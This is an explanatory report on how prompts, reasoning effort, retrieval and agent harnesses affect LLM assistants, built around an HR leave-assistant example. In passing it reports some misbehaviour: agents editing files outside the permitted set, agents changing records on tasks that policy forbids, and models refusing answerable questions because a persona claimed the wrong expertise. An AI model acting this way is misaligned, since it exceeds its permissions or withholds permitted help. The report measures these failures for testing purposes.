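An instruction such as "You are a world-class physics expert" can help only if it makes the model use knowledge it already has, or present that knowledge differently, because the instruction itself contains no physics.

The Wharton group tested this on six models. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that the researchers used nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 of similar difficulty from another, covering science, engineering and law. Some prompts gave the model the role of an expert in the question's subject, and others the role of an expert in another field, a layperson or a child. The researchers compared each of these prompts with one that assigned no role.

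Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, even when they matched the subject, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Expert roles in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy too, partly because the model declined to answer, saying it lacked the expertise. In some cases this happened in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A company runs this risk if its "payroll specialist" also receives questions about parental leave. A related Wharton report found that threatening the model or offering it a tip did not significantly improve results either.

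These findings are about factual questions with one right answer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six open models on a wider range of tasks. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. But when a model graded open-ended answers, roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and information extraction, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. In one case, a small model playing a mathematics expert claimed that nine of the possible rolls of two dice total less than 3, when only one does.

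Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their scores fit this explanation, but they did not examine the models' internals to check it. Several of the models were also small and old.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They ran each task with and without the role, changing nothing else in the first request. A model judged how expert and complete the answers were, and a program checked strict requirements such as word counts, forbidden words and fixed endings. The table gives the change, in percentage points of each scale, when the prompt included the role.

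| Model | Strict instructions | Expert depth | Completeness of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

All eight models that Ji and colleagues tested followed strict instructions less well when given a role, but not all of them gave more expert answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for following instructions fell by 17 points, and its answers became no more expert. They also warn that roles lead models to invent specific details, but the evidence for this is weaker. The relevant score changed by less than 2.5 points in every model and rose slightly in two.

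Hu and colleagues, by contrast, report that roles help with format. The difference probably comes from how the answers were graded. A model acting as judge may reward an answer that looks like a professional document, while a program that counts words will fail the same answer for being too long.

Vendors have changed their advice on roles. In early 2025, Anthropic told developers that a role could "dramatically improve" Claude's performance, and that year it also listed better accuracy in legal analysis and financial modelling among the benefits. Its current guide still recommends a role, but says only that it focuses the model's behaviour and tone. Google advises putting role definitions in the system instruction or at the start of the prompt, and Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* gives the example of a concise coding tutor. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 suggests a short description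 of personality, and warns against using it to make up for unclear goals. The Wharton researchers also consider roles useful for shaping tone and presentation, so they and the vendors now largely agree. The company can reasonably use a role to make the leave assistant sound patient, but shouldn't expect calling it an "expert in employment law" to make its answers more accurate.

### Reasoning effort as a purchase

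At higher effort settings, a model uses more computation for each answer. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the effort level is an input to the model, which has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. At a higher level, it reads more files, checks more of its work and goes further before asking the user for help. Its private reasoning, tool requests and text for the user all consist of tokens and cost the same per token. In Anthropic's illustration, high effort uses about seven times as many tokens as low effort on the same prompt.

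More computation can't supply facts missing from both the model's parameters and its context. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the context first when an answer is wrong. If the model skipped a file or failed to run a test, higher effort may help. If it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still failed, a more capable model is the better choice. The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, it helped much less with images than with text.

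Higher effort can also make results worse. OpenAI warns that a model with conflicting instructions, unclear stopping rules or unrestricted tools may overthink, search needlessly and produce poorer output. It recommends raising the setting only when tests show a gain. Effort levels also aren't equivalent across models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often outperforms earlier models at their "xhigh" setting.

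Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, judge such purchases by

cost per successful task = average cost of a run / success rate

Cost per correct answer can mislead when somebody acts on a wrong answer, because it leaves out the cost of putting the mistake right. Suppose the leave assistant costs 1p per answer at low effort and is right 90% of the time, while high effort costs 7p and is right 98% of the time. The cost per correct answer is 1.1p at low effort and 7.1p at high effort. But if every wrong answer takes £5 of staff time to put right, the expected total per question is 51p at low effort and 17p at high effort. Cost per correct answer works well for a coding agent whose failures show up in a test and cost little.

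On difficult coding tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that extra reasoning effort raised success for some combinations of model and task and only added cost for others. They also tested a controller that lowers effort, using five simpler tasks. In a harness that used heavy reasoning by default, the controller cut the average cost of a run from about 28 cents to 7 cents, and all 15 runs succeeded at both settings. It saved about 19% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. How much a company can save therefore depends on how much computation its harness already uses.

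### What wording does to an agent's bill

Prompts can also make models use more computation, often by accident. Weinberger and Hozez gave seven models 24 small programming tasks and varied only the user's instruction, using 18 prompt variants. Nine of these kept the goal, the acceptance criteria and the test command the same. The researchers used hidden tests to judge whether each of the 4,644 runs had succeeded. The table shows how much some instructions increased reasoning in the six open models in the main comparison.

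| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens, compared with the plain prompt | What the models did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches and implement the best | 2.4–7.4 times | Worked out about three extra solutions and discarded them |
| Think deeply | 1.6–2.2 times | Wrote more, with no typical increase in ideas, evidence or checks |
| Be completely certain | 1.3–1.9 times | Checked settled facts again |

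The extra reasoning did not improve results. Agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. On easy tasks, the request lowered success from 98.8% to 96.4% and roughly tripled the number of changes outside the permitted files. On hard tasks, it produced almost no gain when the researchers checked it on separate runs, although it had initially appeared to raise success by 4.8 points.

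The models had little room to improve on tasks this easy, and few of the tasks involved a real design choice. Asking a model to compare approaches might still help someone planning a large system, but it seems to waste money on a routine bug.

The expensive prompts were those that asked for more work. Repeating the task word for word added almost nothing to the cost, so length alone was not the problem. An instruction that set the scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and said when to stop did not measurably raise the cost. But when the task description was ambiguous, agents given this instruction failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five under the plain prompt, because they stopped before reading a file that contained the missing requirements. Five runs are very few, but similar failures could happen elsewhere. For example, an assistant that handles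 questions about employee leave might not open the policy for the employee's country if it is told to answer quickly.

### Length limits and the Claude Code postmortem

In an agent, a length limit can affect later steps as well as the presentation of an answer, because text written between tool calls stays in the context. A strict limit may remove notes the model would have used later, along with padding. Models also differ in how much they write by default. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more concise than its predecessor, so an old instruction to "be concise" can make its answers too short. OpenAI recommends stating what a short answer must contain.

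In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes in its own products, one of which was a length limit.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
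| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that people could change it, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic then restored high as the default and chose an even higher level for Opus 4.7.

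Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made earlier changes. To save time, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. As the model lost more of this record, users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

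Human and software reviews and several kinds of automated test had all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit was meant to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write a lot. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words, and final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

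None of the three changes altered the models' parameters. Companies that called the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, while those that used Claude Code got different results without changing anything themselves. Because the changes reached different users at different times, the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

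The evaluations failed in different ways. Anthropic had measured the loss from lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. Its tests for the bug did not cover resumed sessions properly, and its first evaluations of the length limit covered too few kinds of work. The 3% figure comes from a single evaluation that Anthropic does not name, so it is weak evidence of how much the limit hurt a typical user.

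Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Instructions written for one model are supposed to reach only that model. Any change that might make the product less intelligent will go through a trial period, wider evaluations and a gradual release. More of Anthropic's staff will also use exactly the version that customers have. A company with a small assistant can copy some of this with little effort, for example by testing a conversation that an employee resumes after lunch.

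### Moving a prompt to a new model

A prompt that has been in use for a year usually contains corrections for a particular model's faults. If the old model often failed to look up an employee's start date, someone may have added "You MUST ALWAYS use the start-date tool". A newer model that follows instructions more closely might then call the tool even for a question about office opening hours. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, describes prompts as specifications of behaviour that a new model may interpret differently, for instance by applying an instruction more strictly or resolving an ambiguity another way.

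Vendors report that prompts written for older models can work poorly on newer ones. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could overuse tools when old prompts included instructions in capital letters to use them. Opus 5 checks its own work well, so instructions to verify from older prompts make it check too much. Anthropic also says that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. OpenAI recommends treating GPT-5.5 as a new family of models and starting from the smallest prompt that does the job. Neither company gives figures for how large these effects are.

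Researchers have measured something close to this by tuning a prompt for one model and giving it to another.

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested prompts made from models' reasoning, using four models and four kinds of programming task. On average, a prompt made from a model's own reasoning raised that model's score by 3.5 points, while one made from another model's reasoning raised it by 1.3.

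| Task | Gain with the model's own prompt | Gain with another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Writing code | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |

Other results on reusing prompts across models are mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferring system prompts for a test of logical inference led to an average loss of 1.4%, although about 90% of individual answers stayed the same. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut example prompts down to the parts a model needed. Most of the shortened prompts also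 worked on other models, but one failed on all five it was tried on.

A borrowed prompt is therefore often better than an untuned one. But a deployer about to upgrade has to choose between keeping the old prompt and writing one for the new model. The closest evidence on that choice is the programming study, where a prompt tuned for the model in use had a larger average gain than a borrowed one on every task. However, most of these experiments moved prompts between different models, not from one version to its successor. Successive versions may behave more alike, so the loss from keeping an old prompt could be smaller.

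Studies of actual upgrades show that a newer model can score better on average and still get wrong some answers that the older model got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. With a different prompt, the losses were much higher for nearly all the model families tested. Some of these losses would have happened under any prompt, but the difference shows that the prompt affects how many correct judgements an upgrade loses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single sign, such as low confidence in the new model, that predicted which answers would go wrong across all the tasks.

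Companies often can't avoid the problem by staying with the old model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that the system's provider has been retiring models roughly every 12 months. A single question may also pass through several prompts, such as a safety check, a rewritten search query and a final formatting step, and the company has to check each one again when the model changes.

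Tursio, a software company, describes its method in *Prompt Migration* (2025). Its team runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites only the prompts that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. It then runs regression tests on its current workload. The first migration took a couple of months, and the method reduced that to a couple of weeks. Rewriting only the failing prompts saves work, but it leaves in place old instructions that do no visible harm but may still hold the new model back. Finding them requires removing instructions and testing again, as Anthropic did with its length limit.

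## What the model remembers and what it is given to read

An assistant draws its answers from what the model's parameters (often called weights) retained from training and from the documents in its context. Stored knowledge is broad, but it is limited to the training data, which rarely includes a company's private files. No wording, role or effort setting can draw out a leave policy that the model has never seen. Supplied documents can be current and private, but a search has to find the right page and the model has to read it correctly. An employee who gets a wrong answer can't tell which source failed, and the two kinds of failure need largely different fixes.

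### Stored facts that don't come out

Training makes a model more likely to continue certain passages in certain ways, so it can produce a fact easily in response to one prompt and struggle with another. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that club. Researchers call this failure on reversed questions the "reversal curse".

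Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model stores than it says. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, scored them all, and calculated

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of score. External scores use only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability that the model writes a given answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside the model as it reads them. If the probe ranks the answers better than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge. The term doesn't imply that the model is deliberately holding back.

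The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe found more knowledge in every model and for every type of question. It found 40% more on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The expected answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 tries. Yet the probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones. It ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, while ranking by the probability of writing each answer got three of the eight right.

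In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. Pass@1000 would count these facts as unknown, which is another reason not to treat pass@k as an upper limit on what a model knows. But these were small models, and a company that rents its model can't attach a probe to it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same problem using only the answers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without that text, including two that asked about the fact in reverse. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed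 to recall about a quarter to a third of them with reasoning off, and 11–12% with it on.

The failures were most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder for most models, but not in multiple-choice form, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

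Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Higher reasoning effort can therefore help even when a question needs no calculation. Changing the phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This fits the earlier finding that rewording can leave an average unchanged, though individual answers may still have flipped.

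Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only if the model passed all four questions. Developers also tend to include Wikipedia in their training data, so a company shouldn't expect 95% of the facts in its own policies to be stored. For the leave assistant, these findings matter mainly for public knowledge, such as employment law or a common payroll program. Even for that knowledge, putting the relevant page in the context is safer, because the model then only has to find the answer on the page.

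### How retrieval loses the answer

The company's own policy has to reach the model through retrieval. Software first converts the files into plain text and splits them into passages, often a few hundred words long. The conversion may scramble the columns of a scanned table. The split may separate "16 weeks" from the footnote that limits it to employees with a year's service, or from the heading that names the country.

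A search program then compares the employee's question with the passages. Keyword search looks for shared words, so a question about "paternity" may miss a policy on "partner leave". Semantic search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It can match "paternity" with "partner leave", but it may also treat the British and Irish policies as almost identical.

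Company records add other problems. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a simulated company for training and testing agents, deliberately includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that cut off results without warning. An agent that receives 50 of 200 matching records may conclude that the one it needs doesn't exist.

Next, the software ranks the passages it found and inserts the top few in the context. The outdated policy may rank above the current one because it uses the word "leave" more often. If the right passage ranks sixth and the template has room for five, the model never receives it. Finally, the model reads the passages and answers, but it can still take the number from the wrong row or overlook an exception.

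If each of these five steps (splitting, searching, ranking, inserting and answering) keeps the answer intact 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, all five keep it intact only 77% of the time.

### A test with three conditions

A company can find out where its model's answers go wrong by asking the same questions under three conditions: with no documents, with its normal search, and with the correct page placed in the context by hand. An HR team, for example, could do this with 100 questions.

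| Condition | Right answers | Gain over the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40 | – |
| Normal search | 70 | 30 |
| Correct page supplied | 88 | 18 |

The 12 questions that the model gets wrong even with the correct page are reading failures. Higher reasoning effort, a clearer policy or a better model might fix them, though the team should first check that its expected answers are right. The 18-point gap between the last two rows comes from search failures, because the same model can answer those questions once it has the page. A more capable model would help little with those questions unless it also wrote better search queries.

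The 40 correct answers the model gave without documents offer limited reassurance. It may have guessed them from national law or common practice, and it will keep giving them after the company changes its policy.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how often search succeeds. Suppose the model gets 88% right when search finds the page and 40% right when it doesn't. If search finds the page for a share s of the questions, then

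70 = 88s + 40(1 − s)

and s is 30/48, or about 63%. If wrong pages mislead the model, so that it gets only 20% right when search fails, s rises to about 74%. The team can check the estimate by recording which pages actually reached the context.

A higher total can hide new errors. The rise from 40 to 70 right answers might mean that search corrected 30 answers, or that it corrected 36 and spoiled six by fetching an outdated policy. The team therefore needs to compare the conditions question by question, with several runs of each, so that it doesn't mistake random variation for a search error.

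### The same test on 89,000 pages

The data company Databricks ran a version of this test on real documents. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, a series of financial reports that began in 1939 and runs to 89,000 pages, many of them scans. One question is how much defence spending differed between 1940 and 1953, adjusted for inflation. In the main results, numerical answers had to match exactly.

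With no documents, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered less than 3% of the questions correctly. With web search, the best score was 11.3%. When the models received the right pages as PDFs, they scored 36–57%, and when Databricks first converted those pages to structured text, they scored 56–65%. The scores without documents are low partly because Databricks had removed questions that earlier models could answer from memory. It also removed questions that two strong agents both got right. The web search scores might have been better with a higher output limit, since Opus 4.6 reached its limit before answering in about 80% of cases.

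Databricks also tested agents that could search the whole collection with their own tools.

| Agent | Whole collection, PDF | Right pages, PDF | Whole collection, converted text | Right pages, converted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 60.9% | 54.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 54.9% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 46.6% |

Much of what looked like poor searching was poor conversion of PDFs to text, since an agent can't find a number in a scan it couldn't read. Supplying the right PDF pages raised scores by 13 to 21 points, a gain that would normally be taken as the loss from search. Converting the whole collection to text raised scores by 6 to 20 points, even though the agents still had to find the right pages themselves. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the whole collection in converted text than with exactly the right pages as PDFs.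 With converted text, supplying the right pages added only 9 to 17 points.

Even in the best condition, the best agent got a third of the questions wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong statistical formula, which better retrieval would not prevent. Questions about employee leave rarely require a regression, so a company would probably see fewer such errors.

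Databricks sells the conversion tool behind these gains, and the 6-point gain for Opus 4.6 is a difference of eight questions. The models date from early 2026, so the scores will already be out of date. Comparing scores across each row is more useful, because the same model's score changes by 19 to 29 points between the first column and the last.

### Too much text, conflicting text and no answer

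Inserting more passages makes the context more likely to contain the answer, but it also gives the model more text to mix up. In 2023, researchers found that models used information at the start or end of a long context better than information in the middle. Developers have since trained models to handle up to a million tokens, so the effect may be weaker now. A team can test for it by placing the correct passage at different positions among irrelevant ones and checking whether the answers change.

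Agents also collect a lot of text they never use. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents later referred to only 27% of the text their tools returned. The harness can trim some of the unused text, and a company can also make the right file easier to find. Park and colleagues tested different arrangements of the OfficeQA Pro documents. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per question when the files had descriptive names and sat in one folder, compared with 7 to 16 when the files had random names and sat in deeply nested folders.

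A model's stored answer can conflict with the one in the document. Both affect the probabilities of the next token, and the model can give the stored answer, especially if it is the more familiar one. *OfficeQA Pro* shows how hard the resulting errors are to spot. On a question about the federal debt ratio, models without documents used figures from a different government office and the wrong definition of debt, yet were only about 0.5% off. With web search, they still picked plausible values from the wrong sources.

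The HR team can check which source its assistant follows by changing "16 weeks" to "19 weeks" in a test copy of the policy. If the assistant still answers "16", it is using its memory or another document. The same check shows whether an instruction to answer only from company policy has any effect. Documents can also conflict, as the Treasury Bulletins do when later issues revise earlier figures. Labelling every passage with its date and country helps, because the model can't identify the current policy if nothing marks it as current.

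When no document contains the answer, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. By default, models do this far too rarely. Without documents, the models in *OfficeQA Pro* got fewer than 3% of the questions exactly right but declined to answer only 10–15%. They gave a wrong or inexact figure for the rest, which was more than 80% of the questions.

An instruction to say "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers, but it may also prevent right ones. Suppose it makes the leave assistant decline 25 of the 100 questions, 20 that it would have got wrong and 5 that it would have got right. The assistant then gives 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 70 and 30. If a wrong answer costs £5 of staff time and a referral to HR costs £2, the total cost falls from £150 to £100. If the assistant instead declines 20 questions that it would have got right and 5 that it would have got wrong, the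 total rises to £175. The test set therefore needs plenty of questions whose answers are in the documents and some whose answers aren't.

### Knowing how the job is done

Besides facts, an assistant that files leave requests has to know which record to check first, who must approve the request and what else will change when it updates a field. Training can't teach much of this because the details differ from company to company. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark built on business systems with automatic rules, notes that agents given no examples have more trouble predicting the effects of their actions in such systems than in consumer settings.

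*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of supplying this kind of knowledge. The benchmark, from the business software company ServiceNow, has 1,150 tasks in eight areas, including HR, IT and customer service. The simulated systems contain 164 database tables and 512 tools. After each task, a program inspects the databases, and the agent succeeds only if every check passes.

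In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for articles found by an automated search, but the agent chose "resolution". It also failed to send the email because it had no address, which it could have found by following the case to its contact and then to the user's record.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. In July, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran 1,117 tasks in its own harness, so its results aren't directly comparable. Its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. HR was the hardest area, with a success rate of 26%. The firm's current leaderboard, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, includes GPT-6.2 models and still ranks Fable 5 first.

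Malay and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failures. The agents in the main test had received only the tools they needed, and adding up to 15 irrelevant ones hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. Giving the model a plan for the task changed them much more.

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | IT service | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Plan written by the model first | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
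| Plan written by a person | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

Human plans produced their main reported gain, 14 to 35 percentage points, for three weaker open models in the same three areas, which Malay and colleagues describe as the most challenging. The smallest of the three models, Qwen3-4B, scored 37.2%, 23.3% and 36.4% with a human plan, compared with 34.2%, 23.8% and 32.1% for Opus 4.5, the best model overall, without one.

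Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. A company should be careful about what it infers from that, because each plan was written for one particular request. The people who wrote the plans had carried out each task themselves and then recorded the steps, including how the policies applied. The policies were already in the system prompt, so the plans mostly added the work of applying them. A company can't write such a plan for every request, and a general guide to handling leave would probably help less.

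The result also shows a weakness in the model, which failed to work out a plan that a person produced from the same policies and tools. Even with the plan, Sonnet 4.5 failed 44% of the HR tasks and 67% of the IT tasks. But a manager who saw only the 21.6% score for HR might pay for a larger model, when better instructions could more than double the same model's score.

For requests that involve actions, the HR team can add a fourth condition to its test, in which the assistant also receives a written procedure. If that fixes most of the failures, the company should write procedures for its common requests before replacing the model. If the assistant fails even with a procedure written for the exact case, the problem is probably its tools or the model's ability to follow the steps.

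The test should include some requests that the assistant ought to refuse. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* has 30 tasks that are impossible, for example because a tool is missing or a policy forbids them. The best model declined them without side effects only 53.9% of the time. An assistant may therefore change the employee's records even when the policy doesn't allow it to approve the request, and a test with only valid requests would not reveal this.

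## Tools and the harness around the model

The leave assistant's model can't file a leave request without the harness. A long task can take more than a hundred exchanges between them. Guo and colleagues divide the harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context, controlling the sequence of steps, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. Some researchers have found that changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model does, while others have found that it changes little except the cost.

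### One turn of the loop

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to book 16 weeks of leave from 1 June. The harness first builds the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation. Its developers decide how much fixed text to include. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed text in three programming harnesses. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens with every call. OpenCode, an open-source product, sends about 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model only a command line, sends about 800.

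Too many tool descriptions may distract the model. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it had two tools instead of 15. But in EnterpriseOps-Gym, adding up to 15 irrelevant tools made hardly any difference.

The harness then calls the model, with a cap on the length of a single response. If the model reaches the cap before finishing, the harness can either keep the partial response or prompt the model to continue.

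Next, the harness parses the response for a correctly formatted tool request. The model might write in its reasoning that it will book the leave but never issue the request, or it might give the date in a form the tool rejects. The harness can point out the problem and ask again, or end the run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, looked for unissued requests from the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a test of multi-day workflows. With Pi, a small open-source harness, the model planned an action but issued nothing in 40.5% of attempts. They found no such cases with OpenCode.

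If the request is valid, the harness runs the tool and sets a time limit. By default, mini-SWE-agent stops any command still running after 30 seconds. The software installed around the tool can also affect whether an attempt succeeds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which two harnesses gave agents a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. Thirteen attempts failed because of the mismatch.

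The harness then returns the result to the model. It can return a long result whole, cut it short, or show a short preview and save the rest in a file. If the cut removes a line saying that a manager must approve the leave, the assistant may tell the employee that the booking is complete.

As the history grows, the harness may have to compress it, for example by summarising old steps. Liu and Han cite work in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens of context. But compression can also remove information the model still needs. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added compression to mini-SWE-agent and asked two models to write whole programs that behave like existing ones. Scores fell by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers suggest that the shortened history had lost detailed requirements.

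Finally, the harness controls whether the agent continues, retries a failed step or stops. A time limit can end a run after the agent has done the work but before it reports that it has finished. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced code that passed the tests, so a grader that treats every timeout as a failure would misgrade those 22 runs.

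### Evidence that the harness matters a great deal

Zhang and colleagues argue in their May 2026 disclosure paper that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar strength. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it receives only the information the harness passes to it, and it can't correct an error that the harness never reports.

Their best-known figures come from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change the code of real software projects and hidden tests check the result. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor. The two harnesses also differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature. On another public leaderboard, Claude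 Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in three versions of a harness and ran each combination twice.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
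| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as the model did.

Both sides of that ratio depend on how they designed the experiment. They chose models that were already close together on a leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small. The minimal harness had no retries, compression or error recovery, so few companies would deploy it. Without the minimal harness results, the ratio falls to about 3. Moving from the improved to the full harness added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

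*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) found much larger gaps. The study tested three small open models that a company can run on its own hardware, in six existing harnesses. The table shows how many of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified each pairing solved.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
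| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |

Which model looks better can depend on the harness. GLM-4.7-Flash did more than twice as well as Qwen3-Coder-Next with SWE-agent, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was well ahead with OpenHands. Devstral Small did best with OpenHands, whose maintainers had helped to develop the model.

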